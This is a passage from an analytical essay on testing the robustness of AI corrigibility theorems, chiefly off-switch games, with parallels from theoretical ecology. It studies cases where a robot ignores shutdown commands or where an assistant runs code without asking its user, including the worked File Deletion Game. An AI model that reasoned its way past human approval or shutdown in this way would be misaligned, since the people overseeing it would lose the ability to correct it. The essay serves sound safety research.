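That repair fails in turn if the robot can find a way around the button. Carey considers giving the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but not if avoiding it would slightly increase its reward. The scheme's breakdown point is zero, and Carey calls it brittle.

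*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a repeated game of 100 rounds in which the robot ignores a shutdown command because a later round may still go well. The argument works with only two rounds, so the corrigibility result fails at the smallest possible step away from a single round.

People probably make more mistakes when they judge long plans, so Freedman and Gleave suggest asking them only about small, simple steps. This requires more questions, and the total burden of asking grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A household robot that asks before picking up each mug would be harmless but nearly useless. The best robot in their model therefore sometimes acts without asking. The commenter quoted earlier also doubted that people can judge small steps safely, since a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have little idea what they add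 up to.

They do find some reassurance in how their robots fail. The robots mostly pause or look for more information, and seldom carry out the action the human has just rejected. Carey's faulty robot goes ahead with the action, and the human loses 50. Both behaviors count as failures to obey a shutdown command, so an author should report where the result breaks down and what happens beyond that point.

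A result can also stop holding at a particular value of the robot's starting belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a human and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks, where only the human knows which shape she wants. At the decisive moment, placing a block at the side is the only useful move for her shape and one of two equally useful moves for the other. After seeing her make this move, a robot that assumes she acts as if she were working alone raises its belief in her shape from b to 2b/(1 + b). The robot helps her only if this updated belief is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. Below that, none of her moves can stop it from building the wrong shape.

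Assuming a more rational human doesn't change this limit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac overcome it with a robot that interprets the human's actions as deliberate hints. They acknowledge earlier work suggesting that such robots may be more sensitive to modelling assumptions, particularly about whether people actually give hints. But they argue that such a robot still gives the human more control over the outcome.

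*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead changes the robot's objective. It ranks deference and access to the switch above task performance, with weights far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh them. In the illustration, a bonus of slightly more than 0.28 for waiting would restore deference at e = 0.2 and c = 0.6, but the human would get 1.12 rather than the 1.4 she would get if the robot didn't wait. That loss may be worth accepting if the robot's beliefs are suspect, but the original theorem guaranteed deference without any loss to her.

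### When no exact formula exists

These breakdown points are easy to find because the models are small. In the larger model Tong describes, the robot's choices also change the physical situation. The value of asking then depends on future situations, beliefs and chances of correction all at once, and the optimal policy has no known formula. Tong gets exact thresholds by removing the changing situations. This simplification is reasonable as long as the assumption list includes it, and Tong names the full model as the main open problem.

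An author who can't solve for a quantity may still be able to bound it. Tong asks how long the operator who ignores the robot's questions would take to change her mind by watching what happens. Let D be how far her log-odds of a hazard must rise, η the average information from each round, and M the largest jump a single outcome can cause. The expected number of rounds is then between D/η and (D + M)/η. Raising her probability from 30% to 34% requires a D of about 0.18. With η = 0.1 and M = 1, the expected number is between 1.8 and 11.8 rounds, a wide but useful range. Tong notes that the bound doesn't cover the warehouse example, because a sound shelf never topples there and a single accident would make her certain of the hazard.

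Another option is to prove an approximate version of the theorem, with a term for how badly the assumption fails. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) does this for a repeated game that includes the off-switch game as a special case. Its exact theorem applies when the two players' incentives fit together in a particular way, for instance because they share the same reward. Under that condition, if the robot gains by acting instead of asking, the human cannot be made worse off.

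In the approximate version, each player's reward may differ from a shared reward by up to κ at every step. The two players' rewards then differ by at most 2κ per step. With a discount factor γ, which sets how much each later step counts, their total values differ by at most 2κ/(1 − γ). Comparing acting with asking can bring in that difference twice, so if the robot gains by acting, the human loses at most

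$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

The guarantee weakens gradually rather than failing at a sharp point, so whether it is still useful depends on the numbers. With γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 4, and a mismatch of 0.025 allows a loss of up to 10, which is the whole reward for reaching the goal in Overman and Bayati's gridworld experiment. An author who reports such a bound should put realistic numbers into it. The true loss may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. When Overman and Bayati gave the two players different costs in the gridworld, the players still learned to avoid every safety violation.

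If bounds fail as well, the author can compute the result on a grid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this for their error-prone human. They calculated the advantage of waiting over a range of values of σ and β, for a negative, a zero and a positive μ, and drew the line where the advantage crosses zero. Such a chart shows the joint breakdown points. The author should give the range and spacing of the grid, and add points near the line. A grid can miss a failure between its points, unless the author can show that the advantage only ever shrinks as a parameter moves in one direction.

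Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations to see what happens when the robot has limited computing power and can only approximate its beliefs. A robot that kept a single best estimate of the human's preferences, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred. Robots that used three other approximations all sometimes deferred, and their choices were broadly similar. The share of runs in which a robot defers can't be used as a breakdown point, because it depends on how the simulation draws the human's preferences. To find a breakdown point, Benavoli and colleagues would have had to reduce the robot's uncertainty step by step and record where it stopped deferring.

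## Looking for counterexamples under weaker assumptions

An author can raise an error rate gradually from zero and solve for the point at which deference fails. Other assumptions can't be relaxed along a single scale. The off-switch theorem, for example, assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Real humans and robots can violate this in many ways, since each may see things the other can't. An author can still drop the assumption and look for a specific case in which the conclusion fails.

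A small counterexample is often the most informative part of a robustness section. It proves that the theorem fails without the assumption or some replacement for it, and readers can check it by hand. If it is small enough, they can also see why the conclusion fails, which usually suggests what the replacement should be.

To find one, shrink the model until a complete search is possible:

1. Keep a handful of states of the world, and give each player two or three possible observations.
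2. List every policy each player could follow. A policy assigns a move to each observation.
3. Compute the average payoff of every pair of policies.
4. Compare the best pair overall with the best pair that obeys the theorem's conclusion. If the first is strictly better, the game is a counterexample. If not, change the payoffs and search again.

### The File Deletion Game

The code-vetting example from Garber and colleagues, which they call the File Deletion Game, is about as small as such a model can be. A user wants to delete some files, and her assistant has obtained code for the job. The code suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system, with equal probability, and her computer is equally likely to run either version. She sees only the version and the assistant sees only the code. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

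| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Newer code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while older code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0 the user faces +3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she says no and gets 0. On version 2.0 she faces −1 or +5 with equal probability, an average of +2, so she says yes. Each version comes up half the time, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

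To see whether anything beats that, one could check all 36 pairs of policies. The assistant has nine policies, since it has three possible moves for each of the two kinds of code, and the user has four. It is quicker to fix the user's policy and work out the assistant's best move for each kind of code separately.

| The user says yes on | Older code | Newer code | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
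| Neither version | Run it | Any move | 1/2 |
| Version 1.0 only | Ask | Run it or switch off | 3/4 |
| Version 2.0 only | Run it | Ask | 7/4 |
| Both versions | Run it or ask | Any move | 1/2 |

The best pair is in the third row. The code runs in three of the four equally likely states, for (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The assistant bypasses the user on older code because her answer would be wrong on both versions. She would refuse on version 1.0, where the code would earn 3, and approve on version 2.0, where it loses 1. Asking about older code therefore averages −1/2, while running it averages +1. The user is perfectly rational, and her answers are the best available to someone who can't see the code. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an average payoff of 2.

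The example doesn't depend on its exact numbers, because the same pair of policies remains the best if each payoff changes by less than 1 in either direction. If the payoffs change by 1, the older code's two payoffs can cancel out, and the assistant then does equally well by switching itself off. Authors should report a margin like this with a counterexample, because readers may dismiss one that only works for a single set of numbers.

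### Repairing the theorem

Garber and colleagues went on to find a weaker assumption that restores deference. The human doesn't have to know everything. It is enough that the assistant's observation is redundant, meaning that it carries no information about the state beyond what her own observation already carries. In symbols, with S for the state and O for each player's observation,

$$P(O_A \mid S, O_H) = P(O_A \mid O_H).$$

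When this holds, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always asking.

The proof compares two games. In the first, the assistant sees exactly what the human sees, so the human can make any decision the assistant could, and always asking her is optimal. In the second, the assistant sees its real observation, a noisy version of hers. The noise can't raise the best achievable payoff, because the assistant could have added it in the first game. Always asking earns the same payoff in both games because it ignores the assistant's observation, so it is still optimal in the second. The claim about noise comes from the finite-case result mentioned earlier, but the proof needs only the easy half of that result, which probably holds beyond the finite case.

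The repaired theorem is weaker than the original. It guarantees only that always asking is among the best policies, and other policies may tie with it. Garber and colleagues also prove the symmetric result that, if the human's observation is redundant given the assistant's, the assistant never asks in some optimal policy pair. When both see exactly the same thing, both results apply and the assistant has no reason to prefer either policy. Any penalty for asking, however small, would then make never asking better than always asking.

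It would be natural to infer from these two results that deference increases as the human learns more or the assistant learns less. Garber and colleagues tested that inference and refuted it with two more small games. In one of them there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
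| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves on 2.0. The assistant does best by always asking, and the pair averages 1. (An appendix to the paper gives 2/3, but the main text's figure and the table above both give 1.) If she sees the full version number, she also approves on 1.1, which is right for code B and wrong for code A. The assistant now runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The average rises to 4/3, and the assistant asks only half the time.

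In the other game, an assistant can fix the bugs in a programmer's code but may introduce new ones. The assistant knows how many bugs the code has, and the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three cases apart acts alone only when there are many bugs, which is a third of the time. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, or two thirds of the time. A designer who restricted the assistant's view to make it more deferential would instead make it less deferential.

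Giving the assistant a limited channel for messages can also make it ask less often. Garber and colleagues describe games in which the assistant has three possible observations and always asks if it can't send messages. They argue that if it can send one of two messages, it asks with a probability that the game's designer can make as low as they like. Their list of policies omits those in which the assistant always asks and uses one message for two of its observations. Two of these tie with the intended optimum at 39/4, so the printed game doesn't prove the claim. Changing one payoff fixes this. The first two observations each have probability p, and the payoff for acting on the third is 1/(1 − 2p) in one of the human's four situations. Raising that payoff to 1.5/(1 − 2p) breaks the tie, and the claim is true of the corrected game. This correction is an original calculation. A short program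 that tried every policy would have found the tie.

They also checked whether their surprising counterexamples depended on assuming a sophisticated user, who learns something from the fact that the assistant has asked. When they assumed a user who ignores this information, the results of both games above stayed the same.

### How common the failure is

The File Deletion Game doesn't show how often deference fails, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are "natural", meaning common in the real world.

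An author could next draw games at random and report the share in which always asking fails. For games as small as this one, the author can calculate the share exactly. (The figures below are also original calculations.) If no payoff is zero, always asking is optimal precisely when the two payoffs in each row of the table have the same sign, meaning that what the user sees determines whether the action is good. If each of the four payoffs is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, 4 of the 16 sign patterns meet this condition, so always asking fails in 75% of games.

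This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes games in which the assistant merely switches itself off without asking. If the sizes of the payoffs are also independent draws from one continuous distribution, and the four states are equally likely, the share of games in which every optimal pair bypasses the user is only 5/16, or about 31%. An author has to say which of these failures the percentage includes.

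The percentage also depends heavily on how the author draws the games:

| How the signs of the payoffs arise | Always asking fails in |
|---|---|
| They depend only on what the user sees | 0% of games |
| They depend only on what the assistant sees, each sign equally likely | 50% |
| Four independent signs, each positive with probability 0.5 | 75% |
| Four independent signs, each positive with probability 0.9 | 33% |
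| Four independent signs, each positive with probability 0.99 | 4% |

Nothing in the theory favours one row over another. Drawing payoffs from a symmetric distribution means assuming that half of what an assistant proposes is harmful, so it isn't a neutral choice. If a designer has logs of a real assistant's proposals, what each side could see and the outcomes, the distribution should come from those logs. Without such data, an author can report several distributions. The condition on the rows is more useful than any of the percentages, because a designer can check it for a particular product.

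If a search tests 1,000 independent draws and all of them satisfy the theorem's conclusion, the failure rate under the distribution they came from is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The failures could still all lie in a region where that distribution puts very little probability, and the system may operate there.

Frequency doesn't measure how much is at stake. In the File Deletion Game, requiring the assistant always to ask would reduce the payoff from a possible 1.75 to 1. Some designers would accept that loss because, as Garber and colleagues point out, the payoff in the model may not capture everything the user cares about.

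### What AI systems have changed

Searching 36 pairs of policies doesn't require AI. Larger games are harder to search. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game. Many theorems also have no finite list of cases to search, so someone has to invent the counterexample, which until recently could take specialists decades.

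The polynomial Hirsch conjecture illustrates the change. According to the conjecture, any two corners of a polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions) are connected by a path along its edges, with the number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and the dimension. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof found by one of its models, with a version checked in Lean.

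AI systems may also correct people's bias towards looking for proofs rather than counterexamples. In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Experts had spent more effort trying to prove it than to disprove it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. An author who has just proved an alignment theorem presumably has the same bias, but a referee can now ask an AI system to look for a counterexample to the theorem with one assumption removed.

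The search for counterexamples clearly requires fewer years of specialist attention than it once did, but it is hard to say how much the total resources needed have fallen. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human steering.

Some counterexamples are easier to check than others. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which says roughly that a polynomial map is reversible if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. His map has three variables and a determinant of −2, yet it sends several inputs to the same output. It fits in a single social media post, so other mathematicians could verify it easily, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is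 false thanx’* explains. The two-variable case is still open.

The Hirsch disproof is 57 pages long. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepts it because of the Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. That is reasonable as long as the translation into Lean is correct. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that identifies the definitions a person has to read to check the translation. For a counterexample to an off-switch theorem, these would be the definitions of the game, the players' information and optimal play.

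A certificate may also cover only part of a paper. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture consists of a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean has accepted the proof for one such space, while the accompanying manuscripts assert that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

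A counterexample that takes less effort to find is no easier to interpret. The Hirsch conjecture mattered because the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear optimization problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner along edges. Because the conjecture is false, no version that moves strictly this way can be fast in every case. But Huiberts gives the dimension of the smallest polytope in the construction as 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and considers the practical relevance limited. Working software also departs from the idealized model, for instance by slightly perturbing the constraints, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with such perturbations runs in polynomial time. The disproof therefore applies to the idealized method, and changing one of the idealizations makes the method fast again.

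### AI-found results in alignment theory

Alignment theory has at least one result of this kind. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, Mayer (2026) answers a question from the work of CORAL, a small group building a mathematical theory of agents. Kosoy explains in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the group hopes eventually to prove that alignment protocols work under clearly stated assumptions.

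Kosoy had designed an efficient method for predicting the next letter of a sequence. It makes few mistakes on any sequence with a short description based on copying earlier letters at regular intervals. She wanted a similar guarantee for sequences with a short description based on interleaving, in which a program builds the sequence by taking letters from several pieces in turn. The guarantee would follow if the copying description were never much longer than the interleaving one. Kosoy had proved that, for a sequence of n letters, the copying description is longer by at most a factor of order n^(1/3), and asked whether this bound was the best possible.

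Mayer shows that the correct exponent is 1/4. The factor is never more than 2n^(1/4), and for some sequences it comes close to n^(1/4), so this approach can't give the hoped-for guarantee, though some other efficient predictor might. Kosoy had also proved the guarantee for "synchronous" programs, a restricted class of interleaving programs. This restriction plays the same role as the redundancy condition in the off-switch game, and Mayer's lower bound implies that the restriction excludes some short descriptions.

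AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI found the constructions and proofs, and wrote the Lean version. OpenAI's Codex first reached an exponent of 1/6, and Claude Opus later found sequences that approach 1/4. Each company's models reviewed the other's work without seeing earlier reviews. Even so, three of four full audits of the paper found errors that the agents had to correct. Mayer chose the questions, checked the main formal statements against the text, and caught a missing converse in the part about synchronous programs.

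*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also credits AI with substantial help on its mathematics, which concerns agents who fail to cooperate with their future selves. Neither work weakens an assumption about human oversight. The literature seems to contain no AI-found counterexamples to off-switch theorems yet, although off-switch games are much smaller than the problems AI systems solved in 2026.

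An author who tries such a search and finds nothing should report the model, instructions and compute used, and the class of games searched. Testing the search on a claim already known to be false would also help. For instance, one could ask the system to prove or refute deference without the redundancy condition, and see whether it finds something like the File Deletion Game. If it doesn't, its failure to find a counterexample with the condition in place is very weak evidence that none exists.

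## Changing the shape of a function: the practice in theoretical ecology

The error-rate calculations above assumed that the human is equally careless whatever is at stake. Nobody knows how her errors depend on the stakes, so any formula for them is partly a guess. Ecologists have a similar problem. They know that a predator eats more when prey are common and that it eventually gets full, but many formulas fit that description. To see whether the choice of formula matters, some ecologists check whether several quite different models give the same result. Others test one model for structural sensitivity by replacing a function with a nearly identical one.

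### Several false models, one result

A faithful model of a natural population might need a hundred equations and quantities that would each take a lifetime to measure. Ecologists have to simplify, and then they can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and called a result a robust theorem if the models agree on it.

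Levins's main example is that species tend to become generalists where conditions change unpredictably over time, and specialists where conditions vary from place to place but stay constant over time. This happens because a population's growth rates multiply across years but average across places. Suppose a specialist doubles its numbers in wet conditions and falls to a quarter in dry ones, while a generalist holds steady in both. If half the habitat is always wet, the specialist grows by 12.5% per generation and outgrows the generalist. If wet and dry years alternate, the specialist halves every two years and the generalist outlasts it. Levins derived this pattern from a model with two kinds of environment, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that adds the rules of inheritance.

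Levins also gave an example of a "fragile" theorem, one that fails this test. In the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, a higher rate of increase r leads to a smaller average population when the environment fluctuates. But if an outside predator removes a constant fraction p, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K = 100 and p = 0.1, the population is 50 when r = 0.2 and 90 when r = 1. A second model, with many species, had given the same result as the first. Levins traced both derivations to the same unintended feature, which is that a high r also makes populations crash faster, so the agreement between the two models gave little support for the theorem.

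### The Volterra principle

The best-known robust theorem in ecology concerns predators and prey. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. In the Lotka–Volterra model,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx - axy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = bxy - my.$$

Prey multiply at rate r and predators eat them at a rate set by a. Predators gain from eating at a rate set by b and die at rate m. The populations hold steady when there are x = m/b prey and y = r/a predators. Otherwise they cycle around this balance point forever, but their averages over a cycle still equal m/b and r/a. This is because the logarithm of y changes at the rate bx − m and returns to its starting value after each cycle, so bx − m averages zero.

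A poison that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the average number of prey goes up and the average number of predators goes down. With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.02 and m = 0.5, the averages are 25 prey and 10 predators. If the poison kills an extra 0.2 of each population per unit of time, they become 35 prey and 8 predators. This is the Volterra principle, and it implies that a pesticide can increase the number of pests. Volterra used it to explain why the share of predatory fish in Adriatic catches rose when the First World War reduced fishing, although Pearson disputed the statistics in 1927.

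The model's endless cycles are an artifact, since adding small terms to the equations changes the behaviour completely. The principle is much more robust. Weisberg and Reisman found it in models where prey have limited food and where predators get full, and in two simulations that track individual animals and include chance.

Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, replaced the variants that use differential equations with a single theorem. Write rf(x) for the growth rate per prey animal and p(x) for the amount each predator eats:

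$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,r f(x) - p(x)\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = p(x)\,y - my.$$

At the balance point, p(x) = m, so there are rf(x)/m predators per prey animal. Poison lowers r and raises m. It also raises x, because the predators now need more food to keep their numbers steady. As long as f does not increase with x, the ratio must fall, whatever the formulas for f and p. Räz advises looking for a general theorem like this whenever several variants in one mathematical framework give the same statement by similar proofs. The theorem does not cover the simulations of individual animals, which belong to a different framework.

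A general proof also makes it easier to find where a result fails. Scarce prey might grow faster per head as they become more numerous. If f doubled while r fell by a tenth and m rose by half, the ratio of predators to prey would rise by a fifth. Räz concludes that Weisberg and Reisman's wording is incorrect because that wording requires only that predators reduce prey and prey increase predators.

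He adds that the principle can fail even when the balance point is stable. But his argument compares the slopes of f and p, whereas the ratio depends on their proportional growth. A new calculation using proportional growth shows that, in this family of models, a stable balance point guarantees that a small dose of poison lowers the ratio, as long as predators eat more when prey are more common. The ratio could fail to fall only if the dose were large enough to move the balance point across a range where it is unstable. Räz also points out that if the populations keep cycling, their averages may no longer match the balance point, so the theorem may not describe them.

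### Three curves that look the same

The Volterra principle needs only the general shape of each function. Other conclusions depend on details that nobody can see on a graph. The Rosenzweig–MacArthur model gives the prey a carrying capacity K, the largest population their environment can support:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right) - f(x)\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(x)\,y - my.$$

Here f(x) is the feeding curve, the amount each predator eats when the prey density is x. At low K the two species coexist steadily. Above a critical value of K, which a conservationist would want to know, their populations oscillate and can both come close to extinction.

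*Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure* (Fussmann and Blasius, 2005) compares three feeding curves. Holling's formula is derived from the time a predator spends searching for and handling prey, and Ivlev's from its maximum rate of digestion. The hyperbolic tangent has no biological derivation. All three curves start at zero, rise, and level off. With suitable parameters they are nearly indistinguishable, but they give different critical values of K. *Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models* (Wyse, Martignoni and colleagues, 2022) puts the difference at up to 2000%.

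The standard stability condition explains why. If x is the prey density at the balance point, the critical carrying capacity is

$$K = x + \frac{1}{B}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{x} - \frac{f'(x)}{f(x)}.$$

B measures how much the feeding curve bends near the balance point. For a straight line through the origin it would be zero, and the populations would be stable at any K. The values below use r = 1 and m = 0.1, as Fussmann and Blasius did:

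| | Holling | Ivlev | Hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 3.05x/(1 + 2.68x) | 1 − e^(−2x) | 0.99 tanh(1.48x) |
| Amount eaten at x = 1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Amount eaten at x = 0.05 | 0.134 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Balance point x | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.068 |
| B | 2.44 | 0.98 | 0.0995 |
| Critical K | 0.445 | 1.07 | 10.12 |

B is a small difference between two large numbers (14.60 and 14.50 for the hyperbolic tangent), and K depends on 1/B, so a slight change in the curve changes K greatly. The curves also agree less well than they appear to. The fit covers densities from 0 to 4, but the balance point is below 0.07, where the predator eats almost twice as much under Holling's curve as under the hyperbolic tangent.

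Wyse and colleagues found the same problem in the Leslie–Gower–May model, where the number of predators the environment can support depends on the number of prey. Stability ends at K = 5.55 with Holling's curve, 12.09 with Ivlev's and 26.36 with the hyperbolic tangent. When they refitted the other two curves to Holling's over a narrow range around the balance point, the three values became 5.55, 5.86 and 6.05, and those in the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model became 0.445, 0.463 and 0.773. Refitting shows ecologists where to take more measurements if they have data, but otherwise it only pulls the results towards whichever curve the modeller picked as the reference.

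They also spliced curves, using one formula at low prey densities and another at higher densities, and reported that no single range of densities determined the outcome in the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model. That can't be right for the loss of stability, because the formula for K uses only the curve's height and slope at the balance point, which is in the lowest range. They seem to have swapped two labels in their table. If the labels are switched, each listed splice loses stability exactly where its low-density piece does.

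Barraquand (2022), in *No sensitivity to functional forms in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model*, questioned how much the choice of curve matters in nature. When he added strong random variation to the growth of both species, the three versions of the model behaved almost alike. At K = 0.5, only the Holling version cycles when there is no noise, but all three swing widely when noise is added. In each version the populations oscillate as they slowly return to equilibrium, so the next disturbance arrives before they settle. Weaker noise left some differences, but much smaller ones than in the original model. The exact K at which stability ends still depends on the curve, but in a noisy environment an ecologist may care more about the size of the swings, which hardly depends on it.

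Sensitivity can depend on which conclusion the author tests. In *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect*, the overall arrangement of possible behaviours stays the same across three formulas for one function, but the predictions for a fixed set of parameters can differ considerably.

Testing three named curves leaves infinitely many untested. Adamson and Morozov (2020), in *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*, consider every function that stays within a set distance of a base curve, has the right general shape, and does not bend too sharply. The limit on bending is necessary because a tiny wiggle could otherwise give the curve any slope at the balance point. If a share s of these functions makes the balance point stable, the degree of structural sensitivity is

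$$\Delta = 4s(1-s),$$

which is 0 when all the functions agree and 1 when they split evenly. As with randomly drawn games, the share depends on a probability distribution that the author has to choose.

*Modeling Cost-Associated Cooperation* (2025) uses this measure in a section on robustness. It treats the model as insensitive when the degree is below 5%, meaning that at most about 1.3% of the functions disagree with the rest. When the permitted distance from the base curve rises from 0.05 to 0.1, the model becomes sensitive from the outset. An author who reports the degree should therefore report the distance too.

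### The shape of human error

The same test is easy to run on the off-switch game. (The calculations in this part are original.) Suppose the human wavers when little is at stake, and lets the action go ahead with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u/b}},$$

where a larger b means a more careless human. In the base case, the robot stops deferring once b passes about 4.05. At that point she vetoes 32% of good actions and approves 23% of bad ones, an average error rate of 30.3%. With a constant error rate, the breakdown point was 29.4%. The shape of the curve hardly matters here, and a paper should report that.

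It should also explain why. Let e(u) be the probability that she chooses wrongly when the action is worth u. Each mistake costs her the size of u, so waiting is at least as good as acting when

$$E[\,|u|\,e(u)\,] \le L,$$

where L is again the expected harm that a perfect veto would prevent. This holds for every error curve and every belief. In the base case the only possible stakes are 3 and 5, which are too close together for the slope of the curve to make much difference. As long as she errs no more often at 5 than at 3, the average error rate at which deference fails must lie between 29.4% and 33.3%. If her errors can follow any pattern at all, it lies between 20% and 33.3%.

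The picture changes when the stakes vary more widely:

| The robot's belief about u | Breakdown point, constant error rate | Breakdown point, fewer errors at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| +3 with probability 0.8, −5 otherwise | 29.4% | 30.3% |
| +3 with probability 0.95, −5 otherwise | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Hotel booking, anywhere from −40 to 60 | 31% | 36% |
| Hotel booking, anywhere from −10 to 90 | 1.2% | 7.9% |

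The confident hotel-booking robot tolerates more than six times as many errors when they fall mostly on bookings that hardly matter. An author who tested only the base case and reported that the function's shape makes little difference would mislead anyone building such a robot.

Even nearly identical curves can give different results. If the human's probability of approving changes by at most h at every u, the value of waiting changes by at most h(G + L), where G is the expected gain from good actions. In the base case, where the margin in favour of waiting is 1, a change of one percentage point moves this value by at most 0.034. For the confident hotel-booking robot, whose margin is only 0.5, the same change can move it by 0.41. A constant error rate of 1.3%, which would be hard to tell from zero on a graph, is enough to make that robot stop asking. The off-switch game is therefore structurally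 sensitive for some beliefs and not for others. Since each error counts in proportion to the stakes, the most useful data would be on how often people err when a lot is at stake.

*Spatio-temporal pattern formation under varying functional response parametrizations* (2025) gradually blends Holling's curve into Ivlev's to check whether new behaviour appears in between. This check is unnecessary in the off-switch game, because blending two error curves only blends the two values of waiting. If the robot waits under both curves, it also waits under every mixture.

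### When the robot infers goals from behaviour

The robot in the off-switch game averages over the human's choices. A robot that learns goals from behaviour has to infer what the person wants from their choices, and this inference could amplify small errors in its model of the person. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied the size of this effect in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their robot watches a person act and picks the reward function under which those actions were most probable, given its model of how people choose. They compared the error in the inferred reward with the error in the human model, and measured the model error by KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ).

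Hong and colleagues prove a discouraging worst-case theorem. It applies to any set of observed actions chosen from a continuous range, and to any limit on the model's error, however small. Some possible human stays within that limit in every situation and is most likely to take exactly the observed actions, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They construct this human by changing the assumed behaviour only at the precise actions in the data. The change is much like the tiny wiggle that Adamson and Morozov exclude with their limit on bending.

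Hong and colleagues exclude it with a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Under this condition, with a constant c that measures its strength,

$$\text{expected squared reward error} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence}.$$

Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound. The bound also depends strongly on the constant c. For a divergence of 0.01, it is 0.02 if c = 1 and 2 if c = 0.01.

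They tested this in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They simulated biases such as short-sightedness and mistaken beliefs about how the world responds, and also used demonstrations from real people. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward when the condition was likely to hold. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and call their assumption that the data identify a unique reward "rather strong". They don't bound how badly the robot might behave given an error in the reward, because in some environments a small error has large consequences.

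*Human irrationality* (2021) looks at bigger mistakes, in which the robot assumes the wrong kind of bias. Treating everyone as noisily rational did far more damage than the biases did when the robot knew about them. For example, a short-sighted person heads for the only reward she can see. A robot that assumes she has seen everything concludes that the reward farther away can't be much better. The bound for small errors therefore gives little reassurance to an author choosing between very different models of human behaviour.

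### Trying to break a model

Some ecologists want these tests to become routine. Grimm and Berger (2016), in *Robustness analysis: Deconstructing computational models for ecological theory and applications*, object to a culture of presenting models as "working just fine". They ask modellers to try to break their models as well, by forcefully changing the parameters, structure and processes to find out when a model's explanation of the observations fails. They compare this to detective work and doubt that anyone can reduce it to a fixed set of techniques.

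*Replicating and breaking models* (2015) adds that ecologists should more often rebuild each other's models and check whether they get the same results. The equivalent for a short theorem is to derive it again by hand, which is enough to expose the slip in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*.

Untested simplifications can be expensive. *Do simple models lead to generality in ecology?* (Evans, Grimm and colleagues, 2013) describes the campaign against rabies in European foxes. According to a simple model, eradication required vaccinating 70% of foxes, and programmes across Europe aimed for that level for about 30 years. But in some places rabies disappeared when only about 50% of foxes were immune. Other researchers later re-examined the target with a more complex model that represents individual foxes and where they live.

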